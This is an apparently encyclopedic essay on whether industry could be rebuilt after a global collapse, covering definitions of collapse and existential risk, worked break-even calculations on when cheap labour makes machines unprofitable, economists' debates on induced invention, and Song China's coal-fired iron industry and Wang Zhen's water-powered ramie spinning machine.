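# Rebuilding industry after a collapse of civilisation, and whether cheap labour holds back machines

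## What collapse, recovery and industrialisation mean here

A nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid strike could destroy industrial society and still leave people alive. Reindustrialisation would mean that their descendants again built a society that runs on powered machinery. Economic historians ask why machines took over production in Britain from the eighteenth century, and not earlier or elsewhere. Researchers in the younger and much smaller field of global catastrophes ask whether that would happen again after a collapse. They borrow heavily from the historians, because whatever kept China or Rome from industrialising might also stop the survivors' descendants.

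Industrialisation is the lasting shift from hand, animal and small-scale water power to powered machinery, with continuing growth in output per person. A village that builds a water mill has mechanised only the grinding of grain, and may be no richer a century later. Several societies before modern Britain had bursts of invention and growth, which some historians call efflorescences, but they did not industrialise in this sense because the growth levelled off.

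### Collapse, extinction and the fall of a state

A society collapses when it loses the ability to make most industrial technology but some people survive. The video channel A Happier World uses almost the same wording in its summary of the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. Survivors may still have industrial goods after a collapse. For example, someone might drive a scavenged lorry on the last of the diesel when nobody can build another lorry or refine more fuel. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the aftermath of catastrophes for the Forethought Foundation, expects leftover goods to sustain survivors for between a year and a decade. She calls this the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a handbook for rebuilding civilisation.

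Other writers use "collapse" for other events. Rodriguez herself means the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications, government) at the same time and for more than six months. Under that definition, a civilisation could collapse and the same engineers could restart the same power stations in the eighth month. Archaeologists' definitions are usually more political. *Introducing Collapse* (Middleton 2017) compares them, beginning with Joseph Tainter's. In 1988 Tainter defined collapse as a society's loss of an established level of social and political complexity within a few decades. Jared Diamond added drastic falls in population in 2005. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Civilizational collapse* follows Diamond closely but requires the fall to reach essentially the whole world.

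By Tainter's definition, the western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century. Middleton agrees that its political system collapsed and its territory broke up into independent states, but he denies that Roman civilisation ended with it. The Classic Maya states also collapsed, but the Maya people still exist. Many archaeologists think that such collapses hit elites hardest and, in some respects, affected the peasant majority least. None of these societies had industrialised. Their histories can show whether a technique outlives the state that paid for it, but their collapses were not small-scale versions of a worldwide one.

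The ruin of a city is not a collapse of civilisation. According to A Happier World, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine in ten buildings, yet within days a few trains were running and the water pumps worked, and within a decade the population had returned to its previous size. Hiroshima could draw on railway workers, pump fitters and steel from the rest of Japan, but after a global collapse there would be no outside help.

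Extinction, the death of every human being, is much harder to cause. Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth at 100 to 1,000 people and offers a toy calculation. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99 per cent chance for each, it rises to 45 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that independence is a weak assumption, because a nuclear winter would strike many groups at once. Her minimum is also at the low end of the proposals that Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) cite in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, which run from 150 people to 40,000.

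Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Even if she is wrong by a factor of ten, a wide range of catastrophes would end industry without causing extinction. It is less clear how severe a catastrophe would have to be to end industry. One expert told her that the world economy might collapse if 40 per cent of people died or stopped working, though she found no written source for the figure. A Happier World doubts that even the death of 99 per cent would cause a collapse, because the 80 million survivors would still have machines and libraries, and would probably include some engineers.

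### How much the survivors lose

A collapse can have three levels of severity. Survivors may lose only industry, both industry and farming, or both of these along with most of the old society's records and skills. Baum and colleagues distinguish losing only industry from losing farming as well. The loss of records and skills needs a separate category because it affects whether people have to invent things or can copy them.

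*How long until recovery after collapse*, part of an ongoing literature review, divides recovery into three stages: from foraging to early farming or herding, from there to a developed pre-industrial society, and from that to industry. Survivors who lost industry but kept a productive agriculture, with ploughing, livestock and milling, would have only the last stage to repeat, while foragers would have to go through all three. Baum and colleagues expect industry to return only after farming, because without surplus food nobody is free to dig ore or build engines. In a draft on reindustrialisation, Rodriguez estimates from Dartnell's book that survivors who regained the methods of Britain's agricultural revolution could feed five other people for each farm worker, though she later published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

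A worldwide loss of farming is also harder to imagine. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers today, and even if farming did lapse, some of its products would survive. Baum and colleagues point out that "heirloom" crops yield far more than anything the earliest farmers had, although some newer varieties may do badly without modern chemicals. The Svalbard seed vault holds more than a million samples, according to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026). But modern farming has left salt in some soils and stripped others. Baum and colleagues add that most of the accessible phosphorus, an essential fertiliser, will be gone, but Rodriguez thinks there is enough for several centuries.

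The third depth concerns the technological stock, meaning all the techniques, skills, records, tools and machines a society has at a given time. If survivors had to rediscover everything, Rodriguez writes, reaching industry could easily take as long as it did the first time, or longer. A loss on that scale can happen gradually after the catastrophe, as the people who once ran the power stations and chemical plants die and their grandchildren have no use for what they knew. The most likely survivors are subsistence farmers and foragers, who can feed themselves when supply chains fail, but they may be badly placed to prevent this loss. Baum and colleagues suspect that scientific habits of thought would be less likely to persist in a population descended mainly from them.

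Recovery means regaining lost capacities, and it can be partial. A society could regain its farms, towns and written law and go no further. Reindustrialisation is recovery that reaches powered machinery and continuing growth. A recovered civilisation need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in the definitions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper on catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* describes recovery with two numbers, the fraction that a civilisation regains and the delay before it does so. In that model, preserved knowledge raises the fraction, and faster rebuilding of institutions and technology shortens the delay. In practice, preserved knowledge would presumably shorten the delay too, since people with a good manual could rebuild sooner.

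### Why a permanent collapse would matter so much

Much of the interest in reindustrialisation comes from the study of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined this as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition covers a collapse that is never reversed, but not a terrible war from which humanity eventually recovers. Bostrom used the word "crunches" for outcomes like permanent collapse, in which human life goes on but never develops much beyond its present powers.

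He suggested in *Existential Risks* that a collapse might end in a crunch because later societies might find the most easily worked coal, oil and minerals already gone, and so be unable to climb back to the present level. He added that the survival of plenty of information about modern technology could make the climb easier, but he put no figures on either effect. He also judged a crunch much less probable than sudden extinction and did not want it to dominate people's thinking at the time.

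Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists "unrecovered collapse" as a form of permanent stagnation and ranks it as comparable in seriousness to extinction. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, likewise names unrecoverable collapse, extinction and permanent dystopia as the three ways to lose humanity's future. The stakes in these arguments are high because that future could be so long. Ord writes that humanity is about 200,000 years old and that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. Bostrom assumes a longer period, with a billion people alive at any time for a billion years. If each person lives for roughly a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

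Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first would still have all of later history ahead of them. How much that history would be worth depends on whether they recover. A delay of ten thousand years would be dreadful for the people who lived through it but would barely change Parfit's comparison. If recovery never came, the loss from the 99 per cent war would be much closer to the loss from the war that kills everybody.

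Whether permanent collapse would be nearly as bad as extinction is partly a question of ethics. A world of farmers could last a long time and hold a great many lives, some of them good. Bostrom counts it as an enormous loss because he places great value on what a technologically mature civilisation could do, from overcoming biological limits to settling other planets. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive, or about average well-being, need not agree. A second argument does not depend on Bostrom's values, at least if the surviving population stays small. Baum and colleagues think such a population would be unlikely to escape every fatal disaster for thousands or millions of years, in which case stagnation would only delay extinction.

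Bostrom also saw that anyone who thinks a collapse could be permanent has to explain what would stop people from rebuilding, since one would expect them to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war.

### What a second industrialisation would need

Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and spread from there. Researchers therefore cannot compare independent industrial revolutions to find out what one requires, and they can only infer how rare the conditions were. Such a comparison is possible for farming, which arose separately in several parts of the world after the last glacial period, as Rodriguez notes.

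Economic historians disagree about why Britain industrialised. Baum and colleagues set out the main positions. Robert Allen stresses expensive labour together with cheap energy and capital, Joel Mokyr stresses Enlightenment science and the institutions that gave entrepreneurs freedom, and Nicholas Crafts thinks both may have mattered. Rodriguez draws on growth economics and identifies natural resources, man-made equipment, and human capital, in which she includes institutions and culture. Together, these accounts suggest four requirements for industrialisation: know-how, materials and fuel, a reason to prefer machines to workers, and institutions that let people invest.

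Know-how includes both science and tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by practice and example and find hard to write down. A library may preserve very little of that skill. The outlook for materials and fuel is mixed. Earlier generations have burned the cheapest coal and dug up the richest ores, but much refined metal now sits in cities and landfills, and rivers and wind can still power machinery.

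Institutions matter because a machine costs a lot before it earns anything. Someone who wants a mill has to feed its builders for months and then trust that no lord or neighbour will seize it. People with no surplus may be unable to take that risk. Rodriguez describes a trap in which a population grows just enough food to live on, so nobody dares to risk a harvest on an untried method. Survivors might also reject industry if they blamed it for the catastrophe, a possibility that Baum and colleagues raise.

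A society could have the drawings, the iron and secure property and still not mechanise if people or animals would do the same work for less than a machine would cost. A catastrophe would kill workers, which should make labour more expensive, but it would also destroy much of the demand for their work. Baum and colleagues conclude that the net effect on the cost of labour is unclear.

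## Why low wages can make a machine not worth buying

How low wages must be to make a machine not worth buying depends on the machine. It is worth buying when it saves more in wages each year than it costs. For example, a £100 machine that lasts ten years costs more than £10 a year, because the buyer must either borrow the £100 or give up what that money would have earned elsewhere. At 8 per cent interest, repaying the loan over ten years would take £14.90 a year. If fuel and upkeep add £5, the yearly cost is £19.90. If the machine does the work of two people, it is worth buying only when each worker costs more than £9.95 a year, which is its break-even wage.

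In general, for a machine with price P, a life of T years, yearly fuel and upkeep m, and an interest rate r, which replaces n workers:

break-even wage = (A + m) / n, where A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−T</sup>)

If the buyer has to borrow at 20 per cent, A, the yearly payment on the machine, rises to £23.85 and the break-even wage rises to about £14.40. A workshop that pays its workers £12 should therefore buy the machine if it can borrow at the lower rate, but keep its workers if it has to borrow at 20 per cent.

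| Situation | Yearly cost of the machine | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | £19.90 | £9.95 |
| Interest at 20 per cent | £28.85 | £14.43 |
| Fuel and upkeep cost £15 | £29.90 | £14.95 |
| Machine lasts only four years | £35.19 | £17.60 |
| There is work for only half the year | £17.40 | £17.40 |
| One worker with an ox can do the job | £19.90 | £13.90 |
| Owner already has the machine and cannot sell it | £5.00 | £2.50 |

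The ox in the table costs £6 a year, including its feed and a share of its price. Once wages pass £6, an ox and a driver are cheaper than two labourers, so the machine has to be cheaper than the ox and driver to be worth buying. This happens only when £6 plus one wage comes to more than £19.90, which means a wage above £13.90. If the ox cost £3 a year, wages would have to pass £16.90. Cheap animals can therefore keep machines out even where human labour is fairly expensive, as tractor makers later found when competing with horses.

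A family that spins thread at home pays no wages. It gives up only what its members could otherwise have earned or produced in that time, which economists call the opportunity cost of their labour. In January, if the fields are frozen and there is no other work, that cost is close to zero, and hardly any machine would be worth its price to the family.

The last row of the table applies to people living among the remains of an industrial society. Survivors who found a working machine would not have to pay the £100, so they would gain by running it at any wage above £2.50. When it wore out, they would replace it only if wages had passed £9.95. Otherwise they might go back to hand work, even if they still knew how to build another machine. Durable equipment can also delay mechanisation. Reviewing a book on wages by the economist John Hicks, The Spectator (1933) explained that a high wage reduces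 employment only slowly, because owners switch to labour-saving equipment as their old equipment wears out.

Low wages also make machines cheaper to build. Suppose that workers on the ordinary wage made every part of the £100 machine and supplied its fuel. At a wage of £10 a year, the machine would take ten years of one person's work to build. With interest at 8 per cent, its yearly cost would equal the wages of 1.99 workers. It would replace two, so it would save slightly more than it cost at any wage. Cheap labour makes a machine not worth buying only when some of the machine's costs, such as metal, fuel or scarce craftsmen, do not fall with wages. The decision therefore depends on the wage relative to the prices of capital, land and fuel.

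### Buying a machine and inventing one

The calculation so far assumes that someone has already designed the machine. Inventing it costs the same whether the inventor sells one machine or a thousand. Suppose several years of trials cost £5,000. At a wage of £12, each buyer would save £4.10 a year, which is worth about £27.50 today over the ten years. Even an inventor who could charge buyers that whole amount on top of the £100 would need 182 of them to recover the £5,000. At a wage of £20, the saving is worth about £135, and 38 buyers would be enough. In a country with only twenty suitable workshops, the inventor would lose money at either wage, although all twenty would gain from buying the machine at £100 if it existed.

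A small population can therefore weaken the incentive to invent even where wages are high. In the economist Daron Acemoglu's model in *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001), some machines work alongside labour and others alongside a second input, such as capital or skilled labour. Sellers earn more from a machine when the goods made with it are expensive (the price effect) and when there is more of the input that works with it (the market-size effect). If labour becomes scarce, the goods it makes become more expensive, but fewer workers are left to use the machines designed for them. In the model, the market-size effect is stronger if producers can easily substitute one input for the other, and the price effect is stronger if substitution is hard.

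This problem would be severe for small groups of survivors. A settlement of 10,000 people might need only a handful of any given machine. Surviving drawings or a rusty example would spare them much of the cost of invention, but they would still face the other fixed costs of building a furnace, making the moulds and tools, and training people to use them. Trade between settlements would spread these costs over more buyers.

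### Hicks and Habakkuk

The best-known statement of the link between wages and invention is in Hicks's 1932 book, *The Theory of Wages*. Hicks wanted to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour and so few saved capital. He concluded that a change in relative factor prices is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that uses less of whatever has become expensive. In Europe, he wrote, capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, and this had naturally encouraged people to look for ways to save labour. He also considered whether people noticed labour-saving inventions more because they caused more social friction, or whether the growth of mechanical science had favoured them, but neither explanation satisfied him.

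Hicks called inventions that result from a change in relative prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He also saw that an induced invention might have been profitable before prices changed. If wages rise from £8 to £12, inventors may respond with a machine whose break-even wage is £9.95, which nobody would have bought before. Or they may find one with a break-even wage of £6, which would have been profitable even at £8. Hicks thought discoveries like the £6 machine were perhaps not very common, but most likely to matter in trades that had kept their old methods for a long time. If he was right, cheap labour can discourage people from looking for machines that would already be profitable, as well as making known machines unprofitable.

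In 1962, the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk applied a similar idea to the United States. He argued that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarce and expensive. Erwin Rothbarth had explained in 1946 that land was so plentiful in America that farm work paid well, and factories had to match what their workers could have earned on a farm. *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change* summarises his argument (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986).

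Peter Temin objected that neither Rothbarth nor Habakkuk clearly separated having more machinery per worker from having better machinery. Thirtle and Ruttan add that the best machines could have been the same in both countries, with American firms adopting them faster. A fast-growing economy also has newer equipment on average, whatever its wages. Other historians put more weight on America's natural resources, including its cheap horse power. In that account, animals helped mechanisation, because a horse can compete with an engine but can also pull or turn a machine.

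The same distinction between invention and adoption matters for Robert Allen's argument about Britain's industrial revolution. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, summarises Allen's view that the new British spinning machines spread slowly in France and India because low wages made them less profitable there. This claim is about adoption, so showing that high wages also caused British inventors to develop the machines would need separate evidence.

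### Do firms care which cost they cut?

The economist Wilfred Salter rejected the idea that high wages direct inventors towards saving labour. He argued that a firm in a competitive market hires workers until the last one adds as much to its costs as to its revenue, and does the same with machines. At that point no input is expensive relative to what it contributes. When wages rise, the firm should welcome "any advance that reduces total cost", whether the saving comes from labour or capital.

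This does not change the calculation for the £100 machine. Thirtle and Ruttan point out that Salter accepted that firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. But he counted every design that engineers could develop from existing knowledge as a method already open to the firm. Developing such a design because wages had risen therefore counted as substitution, which left little that could count as Hicks's induced invention. Thirtle and Ruttan call the disagreement semantic. That seems fair for machines that need only routine development, but less fair for a machine that nobody yet knows how to make.

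Later economists found reasons why an inventor might still try to save labour in particular. William Fellner argued that firms learn to expect a persistent shortage and prepare for it. Syed Ahmad showed that, among the techniques a firm could develop with a given amount of skill and time, the most profitable can depend on relative prices. Hans Binswanger added the cost of the research. In his model, a firm puts more research into saving labour when it expects higher total labour costs over the life of the technique, and less when that research is hard or expensive. A society with expensive labour might therefore direct its efforts elsewhere if it had no promising way to save labour.

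Paul Samuelson's doubts were about how economists modelled this. In the models of the 1960s, firms could make labour productive faster only by improving the productivity of capital more slowly, and vice versa. If labour makes up 60 per cent of a firm's costs and capital 40 per cent, using a tenth less labour saves 6 per cent of the total, while using a tenth less capital saves only 4 per cent. Labour's share of costs therefore matters more than the wage itself. That share can be very large in a poor village that spins by hand and owns almost no equipment, so an inventor there has some reason to save labour even though wages are low.

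These models assumed that firms choose whatever technology cuts their costs fastest at the moment. According to Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014), Samuelson noted in 1965 that this aim was hard to justify, since one would expect firms to maximise profit over time. But economists could not easily build a competitive model of such firms choosing their technology with the tools of the day, because improving technology and expanding production together gave ever-increasing returns. Later models, including Acemoglu's, solved this by having separate firms with some monopoly power develop the technology and sell it to producers.

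Another objection, which affects the buyer as well as the inventor, is that low-wage labour can be expensive if each worker produces little. Suppose that workers in one town earn £10 and two of them can do the job, while workers in a poorer town earn £6 but the job takes four. The labour costs £20 in the first town and £24 in the second, so the £19.90 machine saves more where wages are lower. Stiglitz (2006), in *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, points out that wages are "high" only in relation to productivity. He also counts the costs of finding workers, replacing those who leave, idling on the job, and labour disputes. A buyer should therefore compare the machine's cost with the full cost of getting the same amount of work from people, which historical wage figures alone rarely show. However, whatever makes workers in the poorer town less productive, such as hunger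 or lack of training, could also make them worse at running the machine.

### When scarce labour discourages new technology

Whether a shortage of workers encourages new technology depends on how the technology affects labour's marginal product, which is the extra output from one more worker (Acemoglu 2010). Acemoglu calls a technology "strongly labor saving" if improving it lowers that extra output, and "strongly labor complementary" if improving it raises it. Scarce labour encourages advances in labour-saving technology and discourages advances in labour-complementary technology.

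If half of a village's 100 workers die, a machine that replaces workers can become worth buying, while a better hand tool can stop being worth its cost. A tool that adds £1 a year to what each worker produces, and costs £80 a year in all to develop and supply, is worth having with 100 users but not with 50. The £19.90 machine replaces two workers. If an extra worker added £8 a year to output before the deaths, the machine freed labour worth only £16. If an extra worker adds £12 afterwards, it frees labour worth £24, which is more than it costs.

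A supplier of technology chooses the level of technology, θ, to maximise G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ), where L is the number of workers, Z is the other inputs, G is output and C is the cost of the technology. The supplier improves the technology until one more step would add as much to C as to G. If a higher θ lowers the marginal product of labour, a fall in L makes further improvement more valuable, so the best θ rises. If a higher θ raises that marginal product, the best θ falls when L does.

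It can be hard to tell in advance which category a technology belongs to. A faster sickle makes another reaper more useful if there are too few reapers to cut all the grain, but less useful if the existing reapers can already finish the field. Acemoglu thinks that much British and American technology of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may have been strongly labour saving, as Habakkuk and Allen's arguments require, but that this may no longer be true of technology today. In most standard growth models, by contrast, better technology raises labour's marginal product, so scarce labour slows technological progress. The long rise in wages since industrialisation fits that assumption fairly well, but Acemoglu shows that wages can rise in the long run even if each new machine lowers labour's marginal product when firms adopt it.

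A shift to machines also does not always make a society richer. Acemoglu points out that, in a fully competitive economy, British firms that copied the machine-heavy methods of nineteenth-century America would have reduced Britain's net output, because labour was cheaper in Britain. The American methods suited American prices but were not better in general. Labour scarcity starts lasting growth only if the machines lead to something more, such as knowledge that other firms can use or a market that rewards further invention.

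Governments can also raise wages by law. Acemoglu finds that in a competitive labour market, under certain conditions, a minimum wage affects technology in the same way as a fall in the number of workers. Kleinknecht (2026) blames the weak productivity growth since 2005 in the United States, the European Union and Japan partly on reforms that loosened labour markets, and he expects higher wage costs to speed the spread of new production technology. He also thinks loose labour markets do the most damage where innovation depends on knowledge that builds up over time, but this part of his argument has little to do with the price of labour.

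### Slavery

Slave labour can cost more than a machine, even though the owner pays no wage. A slaveholder who bought people paid for them in advance, as one pays for a machine, and then had to feed, clothe and guard them. Suppose an enslaved worker costs £40, can work for ten years, and needs £5 of upkeep a year. At 8 per cent interest, the same formula gives a yearly cost of £10.96. This is above the £9.95 break-even wage, so the £100 machine would be the better purchase.

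High interest also affects slavery and hired labour differently, because it makes both slaves and machines more expensive to buy but doesn't raise a hired worker's wage. At 20 per cent, an enslaved worker costs £14.54 a year and the break-even wage is £14.43, so the enslaved worker and the machine cost almost the same. A hired worker would still cost £10.96, now much less than the machine, so expensive credit discourages an employer from replacing hired workers.

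The price of enslaved people also changes with the demand for their work. If labour is scarce and buyers compete, the price rises and so does the incentive to mechanise. If a war brings many captives to market and the price falls to £10, the yearly cost per person drops to £6.49 and the machine is no longer worth buying. An owner who already holds slaves and can sell them faces much the same choice as a new buyer, since selling two people at £40 each would cover most of the price of the machine. An owner who cannot sell them would save only their upkeep, which at £10 a year for two people is well below the machine's yearly cost of £19.90.

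An owner also has to feed enslaved workers all year, whereas an employer can dismiss hired hands after the harvest. Making enslaved workers grind grain by hand in the slack months therefore adds almost nothing to the owner's costs, so a mill would save very little.

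## Song China: iron, coal and a water-powered spinning machine

Cheap labour did not keep every machine out of medieval China. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), ironworkers used water wheels to blow air into their furnaces, and by 1313 at the latest people were also using them to twist thread. The official Wang Zhen described the thread machine in an illustrated farming treatise he completed that year, when the Mongols ruled China as the Yuan dynasty. The Song had governed most of China until 1126, when the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, conquered the north and ruled it as the Jin state. The Mongols then took the north from the Jin and, by 1279, the south from the Song.

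The economic historian Eric Jones argued that an industrial revolution was beginning in China under the Song. Rodriguez, who summarises his case, lists printing with movable type, the magnetic compass, water-driven clocks, paddle-wheel ships, and cargo ships with watertight compartments that carried 200 to 600 tons. Printers had previously carved each page in reverse on a wooden block, but movable type let them assemble pages from reusable characters. With a compass, sailors could hold a course under cloud. Men on board the paddle-wheel ships turned the wheels by treading on pedals. Deng (2000), in *A Critical Survey of Recent Research in Chinese Economic History*, adds paper money and credit institutions, which China had much earlier than Europe.

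### Iron and coal

A blast furnace is a shaft that workers fill from the top with ore and fuel. Air blown in near the bottom makes the fire hot enough to melt the iron, which then runs out. This iron is good for casting but brittle, and workers have to burn out most of its carbon to get wrought iron, which a smith can hammer into shape. In *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, the historian Donald Wagner dates the blast furnace in China to the third century BC, about 1,400 years before Europe had one, although Rodriguez lists it among the Song inventions. The Song changed the furnace's design, its fuel and the source of power for blowing in the air.

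In the water-driven bellows that Wang Zhen illustrated, a stream turns a horizontal wheel. A belt from a second wheel on the same shaft spins a small pulley, and an off-centre peg on the pulley pushes and pulls a rod, which opens and shuts the bellows. Chinese ironworkers had used water-driven bellows for about a thousand years, but the machines became much more common under the Song. In *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, Wagner (2001) thinks the switch from charcoal to coal may have been a major reason.

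A forest can supply only so much charcoal a year, and northern China was running short of wood. The poet Su Shi described city people desperate for firewood, and then the discovery of coal near Xuzhou in January 1079. Local ironworkers used this coal for smelting. Hartwell, the historian whose iron estimates appear below, noticed that writers before about 1050 had to specify when they meant coal, whereas later writers specified when they meant charcoal.

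Radiocarbon dating of the iron provides further evidence of coal use. Charcoal, which is made from wood, contains radiocarbon, but coal is so old that its radiocarbon has decayed. Iron takes up carbon from its fuel, so iron made with coal appears far too old. Three Song and Yuan castings gave ages between 11,540 and 13,840 years, which would fit a fuel of about seven parts coal to three parts charcoal. Wagner thinks the large blast furnaces probably used coal, though founders might have added it later, when they remelted the iron for casting.

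Coal and coke (coal baked to drive off tar and gases) were harder to smelt with than charcoal. Nineteenth-century furnaces that switched between fuels needed almost twice as much fuel and air with coke as with charcoal. Coal also adds sulphur to the iron, and as little as 0.1 per cent makes wrought iron almost useless. Limestone can remove the sulphur, but only in a hotter furnace with a stronger blast. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in England from 1709, but nobody made wrought iron from his iron until a steam engine had increased the water power available for the blast.

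Wagner doubts that the light water wheels of Song China could have produced enough heat to remove the sulphur. He calls this a guess, since nobody has yet analysed the slag from the relevant furnaces. If he is right, coal could replace charcoal only in making castings, such as cooking pots, salt-boiling pans, some farm tools and coins. Analyses of 39 Song iron coins found 0.15 to 2.05 per cent sulphur. However, a nineteenth-century furnace in Hunan, of a type known from the Song, apparently burned raw coal with only three men working the bellows, and people still made wrought iron from its output, though nobody knows how.

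### How much iron did China make?

The historian Robert Hartwell (1962), in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries*, estimated that China produced about 75,000 tons of iron in 1078. He had no record of total output, so he worked from two lists of tax receipts, one for an annual quota for 1078 and one for a "mountain and marsh tax" from some time between 1059 and 1077.

Hartwell concluded that the two lists recorded different iron, not the same iron as earlier historians had assumed, because their figures differed too much. In one southern region, the quota list showed a third of a ton and the other list more than 203 tons. He concluded that the quota came from state-regulated works and the second tax from private ones. Assuming a tax rate of 10 per cent for both, he multiplied the receipts by ten, which gave 35,638 tons for the regulated works and 36,787 tons for the private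 ones. He then added 2,166 tons for works whose receipts were missing, based on the typical output of each kind of works, for a total of 74,591 tons.

Hartwell supported the 10 per cent rate with figures for particular places. In 1084 officials expected 2,340 tons of iron from Xuzhou for making coins, while the quota recorded there in 1078 was 206 tons, a little under a tenth. This suggests that quotas were much smaller than output, but the expected output of one prefecture six years later is weak support for a multiplier applied to the whole country. Hartwell also thought that illegal producers and the smelters attached to mints, shipyards and army units might together have made as much untaxed iron as the taxed producers made. That would double his total to about 150,000 tons, the figure Deng gives for Song times.

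In a thesis the next year, Hartwell estimated about 115,000 metric tonnes. Wagner finds this figure "quite credible" but the calculation unreliable. He credits the Japanese historian Yoshida Mitsukuni with showing that the method is seriously flawed. The historian Tim Wright has questioned Hartwell's broader claim that Chinese iron and coal went through a cycle of growth and decline.

The records therefore allow a very wide range of estimates for iron output. The quota list shows deliveries of 3,300 tonnes, and the two lists together show about 6,600 tonnes if they do not overlap. China must have made more iron than it paid in tax, but how much more depends on the multiplier. Hartwell's first estimate, about 68,000 tonnes if he was using American short tons, and his second are both possible, but neither is a measurement. Even 115,000 tonnes would be only 1.2 kilograms per person a year, about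 the weight of a small cooking pot. The total would have been very large for its time mainly because China had so many people.

It is also unclear whether 1078 was a peak in Chinese iron output. Wagner writes in *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate* that the trend in output after the eleventh century remains very uncertain, and that China had the world's largest and most efficient iron industry until around 1700.

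### Wang Zhen's machine

Wang Zhen's machine made thread from ramie, a plant of the nettle family with long, strong fibres in its stem. Workers first split the fibres and joined them end to end by hand into a continuous strip. The machine twisted the strip to strengthen it and wound up the finished thread.

The spinning machine was a wooden frame about six metres long and a metre and a half wide. Along the bottom stood a row of 32 spindles, each carrying a supply of joined strips of fibre. Each spindle's iron point turned in a socket, and a ring held the spindle upright. A leather belt ran between a large wheel at one end of the frame and a smaller wheel at the other. The lower part of the belt rubbed against the spindles and spun them. The upper part turned a long reel at the top of the frame, which drew the strips upwards through small iron hooks. Each spindle twisted its strip on the way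 to the reel. Because one belt drove both the spindles and the reel, their speeds stayed in proportion and the twist stayed even.

People or animals could turn the large wheel, as could a water wheel beside a stream. Wang Zhen gave the machine's output as 100 jin (roughly 60 kilograms) in a day and a night. He wrote that it was used throughout the hemp-cloth districts of the northern plains, and that several households would bring their joined fibre to the same machine. Sharing it spread its cost over far more thread than one family could have supplied.

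Ordinary spinning wheels were much smaller. *Structural analysis of ancient Chinese textile mechanisms* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes treadle wheels with three to five spindles. The operator's feet turned a large wheel, which drove the spindles by a cord and left both hands free to manage the fibre. Wang Zhen's machine had at least six times as many spindles and ran without anyone handling the thread.

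The spinning machine mechanised only part of the work. Workers still had to split and join the fibres beforehand and remove the natural gum from the yarn afterwards. The Science History Institute's *Weaving History* includes a recipe from 1273 for removing the gum by soaking the yarn overnight in water with mulberry-wood ash, leaving it in lime for another night, and boiling it with millet-stalk ash until it turns white and soft.

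Wang Zhen's machine could not spin cotton well because cotton fibres are only a few centimetres long. A cotton spinner starts with a thick, loose rope of fibres called a roving and has to draw it out while twisting it. Pulling too hard breaks the roving, and pulling unevenly makes the thread lumpy. The machine could not draw out a roving, so it would have twisted cotton into a thick cord or broken it.

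Eighteenth-century English machines solved this problem in different ways. In James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, of the 1760s, a sliding bar gripped a row of rovings and drew them away from the spindles as the spindles twisted them. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, stretched the roving by passing it through pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined rollers with a moving carriage. Like Wang Zhen's machine, all three turned several spindles at once, but they also did the drawing that had previously needed human fingers. Styles points out that until the very end of the eighteenth century, most of the "cottons" made in western Europe contained other fibres or no cotton at all.

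The silk-throwing machine is a closer European parallel. Silk comes off the cocoon as a long filament, so it needs twisting ("throwing") but no drawing out. *The Silk Cycle in China and its Migration* (Zanier, 2020) describes how northern Italians developed special throwing machines in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries because buyers wanted a more perfect thread. Italy did not industrialise as a result, so a machine that twists many threads at once is weak evidence that a society is close to an industrial revolution.

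Cotton was still a fairly new crop in central China when Wang Zhen was writing. Zurndorfer (2005), in *The Resistant Fibre*, reports that before the end of the thirteenth century the Chinese had no efficient way to clean, prepare or spin it. According to legend, a Daoist nun called Huang Daopo then returned from Hainan island with a device for removing the seeds and a treadle wheel that spun several threads at once. One woman could spin more with that wheel, but she still drew out the fibres by hand. Cotton later replaced hemp and ramie in everyday clothes, which is one explanation for why Wang Zhen's machine fell out of use.

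### Was this the start of an industrial revolution?

Rodriguez reports that Jones's argument is mainly about growth. Farm output rose faster than the population, which may have more than doubled in some regions during the eleventh century, and the amount of cast iron increased enormously. The growth stopped when the dynasty fell. Deng notes that two other influential historians, Mark Elvin and G. William Skinner, also treat the Song as the high point of premodern China, with no significant progress afterwards.

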